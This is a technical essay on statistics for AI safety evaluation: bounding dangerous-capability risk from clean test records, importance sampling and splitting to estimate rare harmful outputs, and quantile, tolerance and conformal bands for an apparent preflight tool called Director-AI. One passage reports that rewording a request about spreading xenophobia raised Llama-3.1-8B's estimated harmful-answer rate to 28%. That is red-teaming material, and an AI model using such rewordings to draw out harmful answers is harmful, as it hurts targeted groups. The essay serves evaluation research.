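In safety tests that look for dangerous abilities, a clean record means that the agent never succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one such test by Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task called "Implement paper" into four milestones and started an agent ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each. The agent failed all 40 attempts.

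Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

If all four milestones are equally hard, the upper bound on the chance of passing each one is 8.8%, because at that rate 40 failures in a row have a 2.5% chance. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Unequal probabilities that make the 40 failures at least as likely can't raise this bound.

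With a full reset, the agent must succeed on four consecutive attempts. In 169 attempts, a run of four can start on any of the first 166, so the chance of completion is at most 166 in 16,600, or just under 1%. This bound slightly overstates the risk, because an agent that fails partway through has used up attempts on which a new run could have started. A computer calculation that corrects for this raises the limit from 169 to 185 attempts.

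If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes need not be consecutive. Ten attempts contain 210 sets of four, only seven of which are consecutive. With an 8.8% success probability, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven and over 99.9% in 169. The same 40 failures are therefore compatible with either a 1% risk or near-certain completion, depending on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails.

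These limits hold only if the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this, and it might be false if the agent learns from its failures or if its successes share a cause. Suppose that in 5% of deployments the agent finds a tool that makes every attempt succeed, and that it otherwise always fails. Fresh tests of two milestones would then show a 5% success rate for each, suggesting a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts, when the actual chance is 5%.

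### Importance sampling

Ruling out a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws with no failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary sample will almost certainly give an estimate of zero if the event is rare enough. *Importance sampling* addresses this by drawing from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference.

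Call the model of interest the target and the other one the proposal. The operator draws *n* answers from the proposal and checks each one. For every answer *y* that fails, the operator then computes P(y), the probability that the target would write exactly that text, and Q(y), the probability that the proposal would. Each is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the text. The failed answer gets the weight

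w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)

and the estimate of the target's failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by *n*. An answer that passes adds nothing. The method works because the proposal writes *y* with probability Q(y), and Q(y) · P(y)/Q(y) = P(y), so on average each failure counts exactly as much as it should.

Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 runs and the proposal fails once in five, with every failing answer 2,000 times more likely under the proposal. Among 500 draws from the proposal, about 100 fail. Each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the target. A sample of 500 from the target itself would contain no failures 95% of the time.

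Angell and colleagues build their proposal by *activation steering*. They record a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the proposal similar to the target, they can also mix in the target's token probabilities at each step or switch to the target after a set number of tokens. They choose the settings using 10% of the requests.

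The resulting estimates match those from ordinary sampling and need 10 to 20 times fewer draws; 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because its reference values come from 10,000 ordinary draws. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, that many draws contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues exclude requests with no failures in the reference sample from their main comparison. Some of their estimates are far below one in a million, too low for 10,000 draws to confirm.

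An estimate also applies only to the exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues rewrote each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. The worst rewrite of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

### When the proposal misses the failure

In the example above, suppose the target also fails in a second way, once in 1,000 runs, and the proposal fails in this way only once in a million. The true failure probability is then 0.11%. But 500 draws from the proposal will almost never include the second kind of failure, so the estimate will usually be about 0.01%, one-eleventh of the true value. If such a failure does appear, its weight is 1,000 and the estimate jumps to over 200%.

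The estimate is still *unbiased* as long as the proposal can produce the second failure, meaning that its average over endless repetitions is correct, but a single estimate can still be wrong. If the proposal can never produce that failure, the average is wrong too. An operator can't use the rule of three instead, because a sample from the proposal with no failures bounds only the failure probability under the proposal.

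Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show that this happens in practice. They study models trained to write more secure code. Their method compares the token probabilities of an earlier and a later version of the model, then pushes them in the opposite direction to the training:

log P_α = log P_earlier + α · (log P_earlier − log P_later) + a constant

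The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the later version, setting it to 0 gives the earlier one, and larger values make the insecure code more common. In one case, 2,000 ordinary draws typically contained no failure, but 124 of 1,024 draws failed at α = 4.5.

Reichherzer and colleagues then estimate the original failure rate in two ways. The first is importance sampling. The second assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in α and estimates the slope from the token probabilities of the failures. The second estimate was within a factor of three of the rate counted directly from a large sample in 37 of 41 cases, which included rates as low as a few in 100,000.

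On one of the longer coding tasks, the direct count gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but none of those failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling gave estimates more than 60 times too low, whether it used the same draws or draws from a proposal chosen by Angell and colleagues' criterion. The straight line gave an estimate 1.31 times the direct count. In another case with poor overlap, a single rare failure carried so much weight that the importance sampling estimate was 11 times too high. However, the direct count in that case included only five failures.

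Extrapolation can also be wrong, because the line may bend. Its estimate was about eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another. When the amplified failures included nearly all the relevant programs, importance sampling was usually more accurate. But an auditor can't check whether they do without the large direct count that the method is meant to avoid, though a wide gap between the two estimates is a warning sign. The tests covered only one base model, Qwen3-8B, and only short pieces of code.

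One safeguard is to take some of the draws from the target itself. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture to keep the weights bounded. If 10% of all draws come from the target, and the weights use the mixture's probabilities, no weight can exceed 10. This stops a single failure from pushing the estimate above 200%, but it doesn't make a missed failure much easier to find. About 50 of 500 draws would come from the target, and they would have about a 5% chance of including a one-in-1,000 failure.

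*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It gets worse with longer outputs because the weight is a product over all tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 145 after 500 tokens. The paper's method retrains a copy of the model to fail more often, and reduces the training pressure when a few draws start to dominate the weights. It can start without any observed failures, whereas steering needs examples of the behaviour.

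Yang and colleagues tested it on events as rare as one in a billion, checking its estimates against reference probabilities that they estimated independently. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small older model, 128 draws after training gave estimates usually within a factor of about 16 of the reference probability. These estimates are imprecise, but they can distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, which would take about three million clean draws with plain sampling.

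### Splitting promising runs

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which needs no second model. The method starts many answers from the target model and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At set points, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops answers from crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that failed.

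For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look dangerous, they have a total weight of 0.01. Replacing them with 500 copies gives each copy a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of the copies then fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 0.001.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however they group the answers, but the grouping affects its variance. They rely on the model's internal activity to detect danger early, so the method would help little with a failure that gives no sign until the last few tokens. As with importance sampling, an unbiased estimate can still be zero in any one attempt.

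Both approaches generally need access to the model's internals or its full token probabilities, so they are more useful to developers and auditors than to an operator who can only send prompts to someone else's model. They are also unnecessary for Director-AI's usual cut-offs of 25% and 50%, where a few dozen ordinary draws are more informative.

### Comparing estimators that can return zero

Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million and an estimator returns zero. The absolute error is tiny, even though the estimate misses the risk completely. Measures based on the ratio between the two numbers penalize the estimate too much, because the penalty for zero is infinite.

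Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *r*, it is

∫ from q to r of (t − q)/(t + ε)^a dt

The small number ε prevents division by zero, and *a* sets the penalty for underestimating a risk relative to overestimating it. At *a* = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. At *a* = 2, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the penalty for one ten times too high.

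One study compared ways to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the most probable next one, using small language models with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The randomness came from the input, unlike in repeated runs on a single prompt. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them.

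Parulekar and Liu's method uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of three steps has a 1% chance given the one before, all three together have a one-in-a-million chance, and each 1% is much easier to estimate. The method fits a distribution to the model's internal activations, and its accuracy depends on how well that distribution describes them. The main alternative recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, which tends to overestimate the probability.

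When overestimates and underestimates carried roughly equal penalties, multilevel splitting did better than the competing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. The competing method did better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, because it is biased upward. A safety team that mainly fears missing a failure might reasonably prefer it, but its overestimates are largest for the rarest events, so it would also raise more false alarms.

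## What does a band of empirical quantiles cover?

The halt rate depends only on whether each score is below 0.60. Director-AI also reports a band from the 2.5% to the 97.5% empirical quantile of the scores. In the running example, it runs from about 0.49 to 0.81. With eight draws, the next score falls inside such a band about 74% of the time, though an operator could easily expect 95% because the band's default level is 0.95.

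### Reading quantiles off eight scores

Each score makes up 12.5% of the sample, so no score has exactly 2.5% of the sample below it. The usual solution is linear interpolation. Number the sorted scores from 0 to 7, and put the quantile at level *q* at position 7*q*. The 2.5% quantile is then at position 0.175, which is 17.5% of the way from the lowest score to the second-lowest:

0.48 + 0.175 × (0.55 − 0.48) = 0.492

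The 97.5% quantile is at position 6.825, or 0.78 + 0.825 × (0.82 − 0.78) = 0.813.

Other rules are also in use. Hyndman and Fan (1996), in *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages*, compared the definitions in common software and numbered nine of them. According to SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017), three of the nine rely on rounding and six on interpolation. The rule above is type 7, the default in R, NumPy and SciPy, although the R Project notes that Hyndman and Fan recommended type 8. The formulas in SciPy's documentation give these results for the eight scores:

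| Definition | 2.5% to 97.5% | 10% to 90% | 25% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (no interpolation) | 0.480 to 0.820 | 0.480 to 0.820 | 0.550 |
| Type 6 | 0.480 to 0.820 | 0.480 to 0.820 | 0.578 |
| Type 7 (common default) | 0.492 to 0.813 | 0.529 to 0.792 | 0.633 |
| Type 8 (recommended) | 0.480 to 0.820 | 0.492 to 0.813 | 0.596 |

Seven of the nine definitions give a 95% band of 0.48 to 0.82, which are the lowest and highest scores. Type 7 gives the narrowest band. The 95% band under type 7 is the same as the 80% band under type 8 to two decimal places.

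The choice of definition can also change a decision. Suppose an operator accepts a prompt only if its 25% quantile is at least 0.60. This prompt passes under only three of the nine definitions. The differences shrink as the sample grows, because neighbouring scores move closer together.

### Spread, mean and failure probability

The band describes how widely the scores on this prompt vary. It isn't a confidence interval for their mean, which is 0.679. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.58 to 0.77. More draws would keep narrowing that interval, but the band would settle at the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

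The band is also not an interval for the failure probability. The Wilson interval for two failures in eight is 7% to 59%, while the band is 0.49 to 0.81. The two are easy to confuse because both lie between 0 and 1.

Director-AI's documentation makes this mistake more likely. In the cookbook, ANULUM correctly calls the interval "a plain empirical band, not a conformal prediction". But on the interface page, ANULUM describes the level of the same two fields, `ci_low` and `ci_high`, as a "credible-interval level". A credible interval is a Bayesian interval for an unknown quantity, but the band has no prior and isn't meant to contain an unknown quantity.

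The later steering feature returns a halt probability and fields with the same names as the earlier ones. ANULUM calls these fields confidence interval bounds but doesn't say whether they hold the same numbers. If they did, the system would compare 0.81, a high quality score, with a risk threshold of 0.5 and escalate the prompt because its best answers scored well.

Applying the quantile rule to pass/fail results (0 for a pass, 1 for a failure) instead of scores doesn't give a useful interval for the failure probability either. If all eight draws pass, every quantile is 0 and the band has zero width. With one failure, type 7 gives a band from 0 to 0.825, and with two, the band runs from 0 to 1. More draws don't fix this. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of its results are both 0, so the band would usually have zero width even after 10,000 draws.

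### The chance of catching the next score

Ranks give the exact coverage of the range from the lowest draw to the highest. As in the first section, if the next score is exchangeable with the *n* already drawn and there are no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank among all *n* + 1. It falls outside the range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so the chance that the range contains it is

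1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With eight draws this is 7/9, or 78%. The shape of the score distribution makes no difference. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, notes that ties can only raise the coverage, so a checker rounding its scores doesn't matter much.

The type 7 band covers less because it leaves out part of the gap at each end. Each of the nine places where the next score can fall has a probability of 1/9. If scores are uniformly distributed, the band loses 17.5% of the probability in each end gap, so its coverage is

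7/9 − 2 × 0.175/9 = 73.9%

This equals 0.95 × 7/9. For uniform scores, a type 7 band with a nominal level of 95% has coverage 0.95 × (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is always below 95%. With 100 draws it is 93.1%. With eight draws from a bell curve, coverage is about 75%, slightly higher than for uniform scores, because fewer scores fall in the outer part of each gap. With eight draws from any distribution without ties, coverage is between 56% and 78%, since the band always contains the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest and never extends beyond the lowest and highest.

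Interpolation is therefore only a small part of the problem. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on average, a share *m*/(*N* + 1) of the distribution lies below the *m*-th lowest of *N* observations. The highest of eight scores is the 97.5% quantile under most definitions, but on average only 88.9% of the distribution lies below it.

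To contain the next score 95% of the time, the range from lowest to highest needs (n − 1)/(n + 1) to be at least 0.95, which takes 39 draws. An operator who only fears low scores can use a one-sided limit. The next score is below all the earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1), so 19 draws are enough. In the running example, the next score has an 89% chance of being at least as high as the lowest draw. (The 0.48 in this example is one result of that procedure, so 89% is not the chance that a run on this particular prompt scores above 0.48.)

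### Tolerance intervals

The 78% is an average over many preflights. If the eight scores in one preflight happen to be close together, their range contains much less of the score distribution. Hulsman gives the exact distribution of the share contained, which is Beta(7, 2) for the range of eight draws. Its mean is 7/9, but in about a quarter of preflights the range contains less than 70% of the score distribution.

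A *tolerance interval* gives a stronger guarantee than a prediction interval. It contains at least a stated share of the distribution with a stated confidence. Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to build one from the sorted sample without knowing the shape of the distribution. Porter, in *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, reports that the method has become popular in the nuclear industry, where analysts use it to set limits from a modest number of computer simulations. The method is simple and suits the existing regulations.

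The one-sided case works like the bound for zero failures. The lowest of *n* draws misses the bottom 5% of the distribution only if every draw does, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 59 draws. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, solve 0.95ⁿ = 0.05 to get 58.4 and round it down to 58, which gives 94.9% confidence, but they acknowledge that engineers use 59.

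In the two-sided case, *n* draws cut the distribution into *n* + 1 pieces. The shares of the distribution in these pieces are exchangeable if the draws are independent and there are no ties. The range from lowest to highest leaves out the two end pieces. Together, these have the same probability distribution as the two lowest pieces, which make up everything below the second-lowest draw. More than 5% of the distribution lies there exactly when at most one draw falls in the bottom 5%. The chance that the range contains less than 95% of the distribution is therefore

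0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

With eight draws, the range contains less than 95% of the distribution in 94.3% of preflights. An operator can say with 95% confidence only that the range contains at least 53% of the distribution. It takes 93 draws to bring the chance of containing less than 95% below 5%.

| Promise | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the next draw 90% of the time | 9 draws | 19 draws |
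| Contains the next draw 95% of the time | 19 draws | 39 draws |
| Contains 90% of the distribution, with 95% confidence | 29 draws | 46 draws |
| Contains 95% of the distribution, with 95% confidence | 59 draws | 93 draws |

A tolerance limit can meet its guarantee and still vary a lot between samples. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 samples of 58 values from a skewed distribution whose true 95% quantile was 27.7. The highest value exceeded that quantile in 949 samples, almost exactly as the formula predicts, but it ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. This variation matters more for the cost or duration of a run, where a single extreme value can be enormous, than for quality scores on a fixed scale.

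The draws must also be a fair sample of the runs. If an operator discards draws that time out, the rest over-represent short runs. McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian's *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) simulated the opposite bias, in which longer survival times were more likely to enter the sample. The standard formula usually gave too small a sample size, and its confidence was far below 95% in almost all cases.

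Assuming a shape for the distribution reduces the number of draws needed. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where *s* is the sample's standard deviation, 0.114, and *t* is 2.36 for eight draws. This gives 0.39 to 0.97, about 1.8 times as wide as the empirical band. The corresponding tolerance interval, for 95% of the distribution with 95% confidence, runs from about 0.25 to 1.11, past the top of a scale that ends at 1. Pál and Makai warn that unwarranted assumptions about the shape can be particularly dangerous. Eight scores are too few to check the tails, and these eight have a longer tail on the low side, where the failures are.

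### Confidence limits for a quantile

An operator may want to know the true 2.5% quantile of the scores on a prompt, the level that only one run in 40 falls below. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, point out that a one-sided tolerance limit is also a confidence limit for a quantile. At least 97.5% of scores are above a value exactly when that value is no higher than the 2.5% quantile.

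A two-sided confidence interval can run between any two of the sorted scores. Each draw falls below the true quantile at level *q* with probability *q*, so the number that do so follows the binomial formula. The range from the *r*-th lowest score to the *s*-th lowest contains the quantile if at least *r* draws, but fewer than *s*, fall below it:

confidence = sum of C(n, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from r to s − 1

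The range from the second-lowest of eight scores to the second-highest contains the median with 93% confidence, as in the first section. The full range contains it with 99.2% confidence. The confidence that the full range contains a given quantile falls quickly towards the tails, to 90% for the 25% quantile, 57% for the 10% quantile and 18% for the 2.5% quantile.

In the other 82% of preflights, the lowest score is above the true 2.5% quantile. The lower end of the type 7 band is never below the lowest score, so it is also too high in at least 82% of preflights. Likewise, the upper end is too low in at least 82% of preflights. The range of eight draws extends past both true quantiles in only 3% of preflights. This is less than the 6% chance that the range contains 95% of the distribution, because it can do so without extending past both quantiles. It takes 119 draws to have a 95% chance that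 the lowest score is below the true 2.5% quantile.

Pourmohamad and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that adjusts its intervals by resampling the data. In their simulations, it often gave shorter tolerance intervals than Wilks's method while keeping reliable coverage. It probably won't help with a preflight, though, because resampling eight scores never produces one below the lowest, 0.48, and so gives almost no information about how bad the worst 2.5% of runs are.

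### A band for every score at once

The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality* limits the error in the observed share of draws below every possible score at the same time. With probability at least 1 − δ, no observed share differs from the true one by more than

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

For eight draws and δ = 0.05, this is 0.48. The exact Kolmogorov–Smirnov band from the first section is slightly narrower, at about 0.45, but the inequality can be used without tables. The original 1956 version had a looser constant. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, credits Pascal Massart with finding the best possible constant in 1990, so a better formula of this kind would not narrow the band much.

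At the pass mark of 0.60, where the observed share is 0.25, the inequality puts the failure probability between 0 and 73%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower, at 3% to 65%, but it applies to only one pass mark chosen in advance. The inequality covers all pass marks at once, so an operator may choose one after seeing the scores. If the operator then lowers the pass mark to 0.45, below every score in the example, the one-sided version of the inequality, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), still gives a valid upper limit of 43%. The limit would be 31% if the pass mark had been fixed beforehand.

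The same inequality gives intervals for quantiles. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) use it to analyse simulated systems in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*. They shift the observed curve up and down by the permitted error, then read the quantile off both shifted curves. With eight draws, the interval for the median is the full range of the draws, 0.48 to 0.82. The data give both a lower and an upper limit only for quantiles between 48% and 52%. For the 2.5% quantile, the lower limit is the bottom of the scale.

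With more runs, the method is useful for quantities that have no known maximum, such as the cost of a run. In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, 100 simulations put the 30% quantile between 9 and 11 but gave no upper limit for the mean. A very rare, very large value could raise the mean by any amount without appearing in the sample, but it would hardly change the quantile.

Getting the error down to ten percentage points takes 185 draws, and five points takes 738. (The guarantee covers every score at one moment. Bands over many steps of a run need a separate correction.)

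### Using the band anyway

The band is still useful for comparing prompts with the same halt rate. Suppose one prompt's two failures score 0.58 and 0.59, and another's score 0.05 and 0.10. Both have a halt rate of 0.25, but the lower end of the type 7 band is 0.58 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The first prompt may need only a closer look at the pass mark, while the second sometimes produces a very bad answer. A wide band can also lead an operator to read the individual draws, which may reveal an ambiguous prompt or an erratic checker.

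The lowest and highest draws are a better choice than the interpolated quantiles for predicting the next score. Director-AI already reports these two draws, and the coverage of the range between them is known exactly. An accurate label for the running example would be "range of eight draws, 0.48 to 0.82; such ranges contain the next draw 78% of the time". The 78% figure assumes that the next run comes from the same model under the same conditions, but the preflight draws come from a cheaper model than the full run.

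Extending the range would raise the coverage, but the eight scores don't show how far to extend it. Conformal prediction widens the band by an amount based on how far earlier full runs fell outside their own bands.

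## How does conformal prediction calibrate a band on past runs?

*Conformal prediction* compares past full runs with the bands from their own draws, and uses the differences to correct new bands so that their average coverage is guaranteed. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, and it works even if the draws come from a model that uses less compute than the full run.

### What a past case must record

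Each past case needs the prompt, its draws and the score of its full run. The operator must have made the same number of draws as today, with the same sampling model, settings and checker. A band from 20 draws misses less often than a band from eight, so past cases with 20 draws would make the correction too small for a band from eight.

The records must also include full runs on prompts that the preflight would have refused. Otherwise the past cases would be easier than the next one, and they would not be exchangeable with it, as the method requires.

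### The procedure

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, introduced a correction for bands between two estimated quantiles. They trained a model to predict the quantiles, but the correction works just as well for quantiles read off eight draws. It is a form of *split conformal prediction*, which dates from 2002. For *n* past cases and a target coverage of 1 − α (so α is 0.1 for 90%), the steps are:

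1. For each past case, build the uncalibrated band from its eight draws. Call its ends *low* and *high*.
2. Compare the band with *y*, the score of that case's full run, and compute the nonconformity score max(low − y, y − high).
3. Sort the *n* nonconformity scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it *q*.
4. Make eight draws on the new prompt, build its band in the same way, and report low − q to high + q.

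If the rank in step 3 is higher than *n*, there are too few past cases for the target, and the band has to cover the whole scale.

The nonconformity score is the distance from the full run's score to the band if the run fell outside, and negative if it fell inside. Four invented past cases show how it works:

| Band from eight draws | Full run | low − y | y − high | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
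| 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.52 to 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.09 | −0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.54 | 0.18 |

Split conformal prediction keeps the data that shape the band separate from the data that calibrate it. The preflight band uses only the new prompt's draws, so every past case can go into the calibration set. But an operator who tries several quantile levels and keeps the one with the narrowest bands should make that choice on cases outside the calibration set.

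### Why the coverage is guaranteed

The new case also has a nonconformity score, *E*, which is unknown until the full run ends. The corrected band contains *y* exactly when low − *y* and *y* − high are both at most *q*, that is, when *E* ≤ *q*.

If all *n* + 1 cases are exchangeable, so are their nonconformity scores, because the same formula computes each one from its own case. Without ties, *E* is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. Let *k* be the rank used in step 3. Then *E* is at most the *k*-th smallest of the other *n* scores exactly when its rank among all *n* + 1 is at most *k*, so

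P(the band contains y) = k/(n + 1), where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

This is at least 1 − α, and rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1). As before, ties can only raise the coverage. For example, some bands in Romano and colleagues' experiments covered more than required on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where many nonconformity scores were tied.

The "+ 1" accounts for the new case. With 100 past cases, the ordinary 90% quantile is the 90th smallest score, which gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula uses the 91st instead, which gives 90.1%. In *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) use the ordinary quantile in practice and prove that this lowers coverage by at most 1/(n + 1).

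### An example with 99 past cases

If the operator has 99 past cases and wants 90% coverage, *q* is the 90th smallest nonconformity score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.09, nine of the 99 full runs fell more than 0.09 outside their bands. Calibration then widens the running example's band from 0.49–0.81 to about 0.40–0.90.

The corrected band is more than one and a half times as wide as the original, even though it is now labeled 90% instead of 95%. It includes the pass mark of 0.60, so we can't tell from it whether the full run will pass. It also doesn't give a failure probability for the prompt.

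The misses can be split unevenly between the two ends. All of the permitted 10% could be full runs that score below the band, which are the ones an operator worries about. One solution is to calibrate only the lower end, using low − y as the nonconformity score. Another is to calibrate each end separately at 95%. With 99 past cases, this means taking the 95th smallest value of low − y for the lower end and of y − high for the upper end. When Romano and colleagues calibrated the ends separately, their bands became 11% to 13% wider on average.

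Separate calibration can still be worthwhile if the cheap model is biased. Suppose its draws usually score 0.10 below the full run. Many full runs then land above their bands, which makes *q* large. The standard correction moves both ends outward by *q*, so it lowers the lower end even though that end was already too low.

### When the correction narrows the band

If *q* is negative, both ends move inwards. This happens when the uncalibrated bands contained more of the past full runs than the target requires, perhaps because the cheap model's results vary more than the deployed model's. With *q* = −0.03, the band in the example would shrink to 0.52–0.78.

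A low target has the same effect. When the full run is exchangeable with the draws, the eight-draw band covers it about 74% of the time, so an operator who asks for 60% coverage will usually get a narrower band. If the original band is very narrow, a negative correction can make its ends cross. The resulting band is empty and always misses, but the guarantee already allows for these misses.

Romano and colleagues tested the correction on 11 datasets with a 90% target. Uncorrected bands covered 88.5% of outcomes on average for neural networks and 92.6% for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The correction changed these averages to 90.1% and 90.3%. For the forests, it also reduced the average width from 2.23 to 1.41 times the average size of the outcome, though part of that reduction came from tuning the quantile levels.

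### What a crude band costs

The proof of coverage doesn't require the uncalibrated band to be accurate. An operator could ignore the draws and start from "0.5 to 0.5" for every prompt. The nonconformity score would then be the distance from 0.5, and the corrected band would still have 90% coverage, but it would be the same for every prompt and probably too wide to be useful. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of nonconformity score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor choice can make the prediction sets uninformative.

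The full run can easily land outside the range of eight draws when the draws happen to fall close together. The correction has to be large enough to cover these cases, so it also widens bands that were already wide enough.

The band is wider when the operator doesn't know the distribution of scores, and the extra width is easiest to calculate for the range from the lowest draw to the highest. Suppose the scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation for every prompt, and the full run's score comes from the same distribution as the draws. If the operator knew that distribution, a 90% band would be 3.29 standard deviations wide. The range of eight draws averages 2.85 standard deviations, and with many past cases the correction adds about 0.49 at each end. The corrected band therefore averages 3.82 standard deviations, which is 16% wider than if the operator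 knew the distribution.

In this situation, the average of the eight draws plus or minus a calibrated margin would work better, giving a band only 6% wider than the ideal. But that band has the same width for every prompt, so it works badly if scores vary much more on some prompts than on others. A compromise is to divide each full run's distance from the average of its draws by the standard deviation of those draws, and later multiply the calibrated margin by the standard deviation of the new draws. This fails if all eight draws have the same score, because the standard deviation is then zero. Romano and colleagues added a constant to the divisor in their version, which improved it considerably.

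### Average coverage and coverage on one prompt

The guarantee is

P(low − q ≤ y ≤ high + q) ≥ 1 − α

where the probability covers the choice of prompt, its draws, its full run and the past cases. This is *marginal coverage*. It is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over prompts, so, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues stress, the one set that an operator actually has can give lower coverage.

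The average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose an operator handles 1,300 prompts, of which 1,000 are easy and 300 are hard, and the band contains the full run's score on 99% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones:

| Prompts | Number | Covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Hard | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| All | 1,300 | 1,170 (90%) | 130 |

The 90% guarantee holds, but 120 of the 130 misses are on hard prompts. An operator who knows a prompt is hard should expect 60% coverage. This happens because every prompt gets the same correction, which is too large for the easy prompts and too small for the hard ones.

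Ideally, every prompt would have 90% coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) notes that many applications need predictions that are valid for a given individual, but that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the distribution. The version of this result that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove assumes that each exact input has zero probability of appearing, which is roughly true of long prompts written by users. Any method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input, whatever the distribution, must then include each possible score in its band at least 90% of the time. An operator could do equally well by ignoring the data and reporting the whole scale nine times out of ten and an empty band otherwise.

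To see why, suppose one request in a billion were a particular prompt whose full run always scored 0.07. The past cases would almost certainly look the same as before, so the method would behave the same way. Its guarantee would still apply, so its band for that prompt must contain 0.07 at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for any prompt and any score.

### Calibrating by group

The operator can also guarantee at least 90% coverage within each group of prompts, including the hard prompts in the example. The operator sorts the past cases into groups, finds a separate *q* for each, and corrects each new band with its own group's *q*. The same proof applies because exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group.

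The operator must fix the rule for sorting cases without looking at the calibration results, and must be able to apply it before the full run. The rule could sort cases by type of task, but not by whether the full run failed. The draws are also available before the full run, so the operator could group cases by halt rate, for example by putting all preflights with no failures together.

Suppose the 99 past cases consist of 76 easy prompts and 23 hard ones, about the same proportions as above. For the easy group, the rank is ⌈77 × 0.9⌉, so *q* is the 70th smallest of 76 scores. For the hard group, *q* is the 22nd smallest of 23. If these corrections are 0.03 and 0.22, the band in the running example becomes 0.46 to 0.84 for an easy prompt and 0.27 to 1 for a hard one.

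The hard group's correction depends on the second-largest of only 23 scores, so it could easily have been quite different. A group with fewer than nine cases gets the whole scale as its 90% band. Finer groups make the guarantee more specific but leave less data for each correction. Coverage within a group is still an average, so it may be below 90% for the hardest of the hard prompts.

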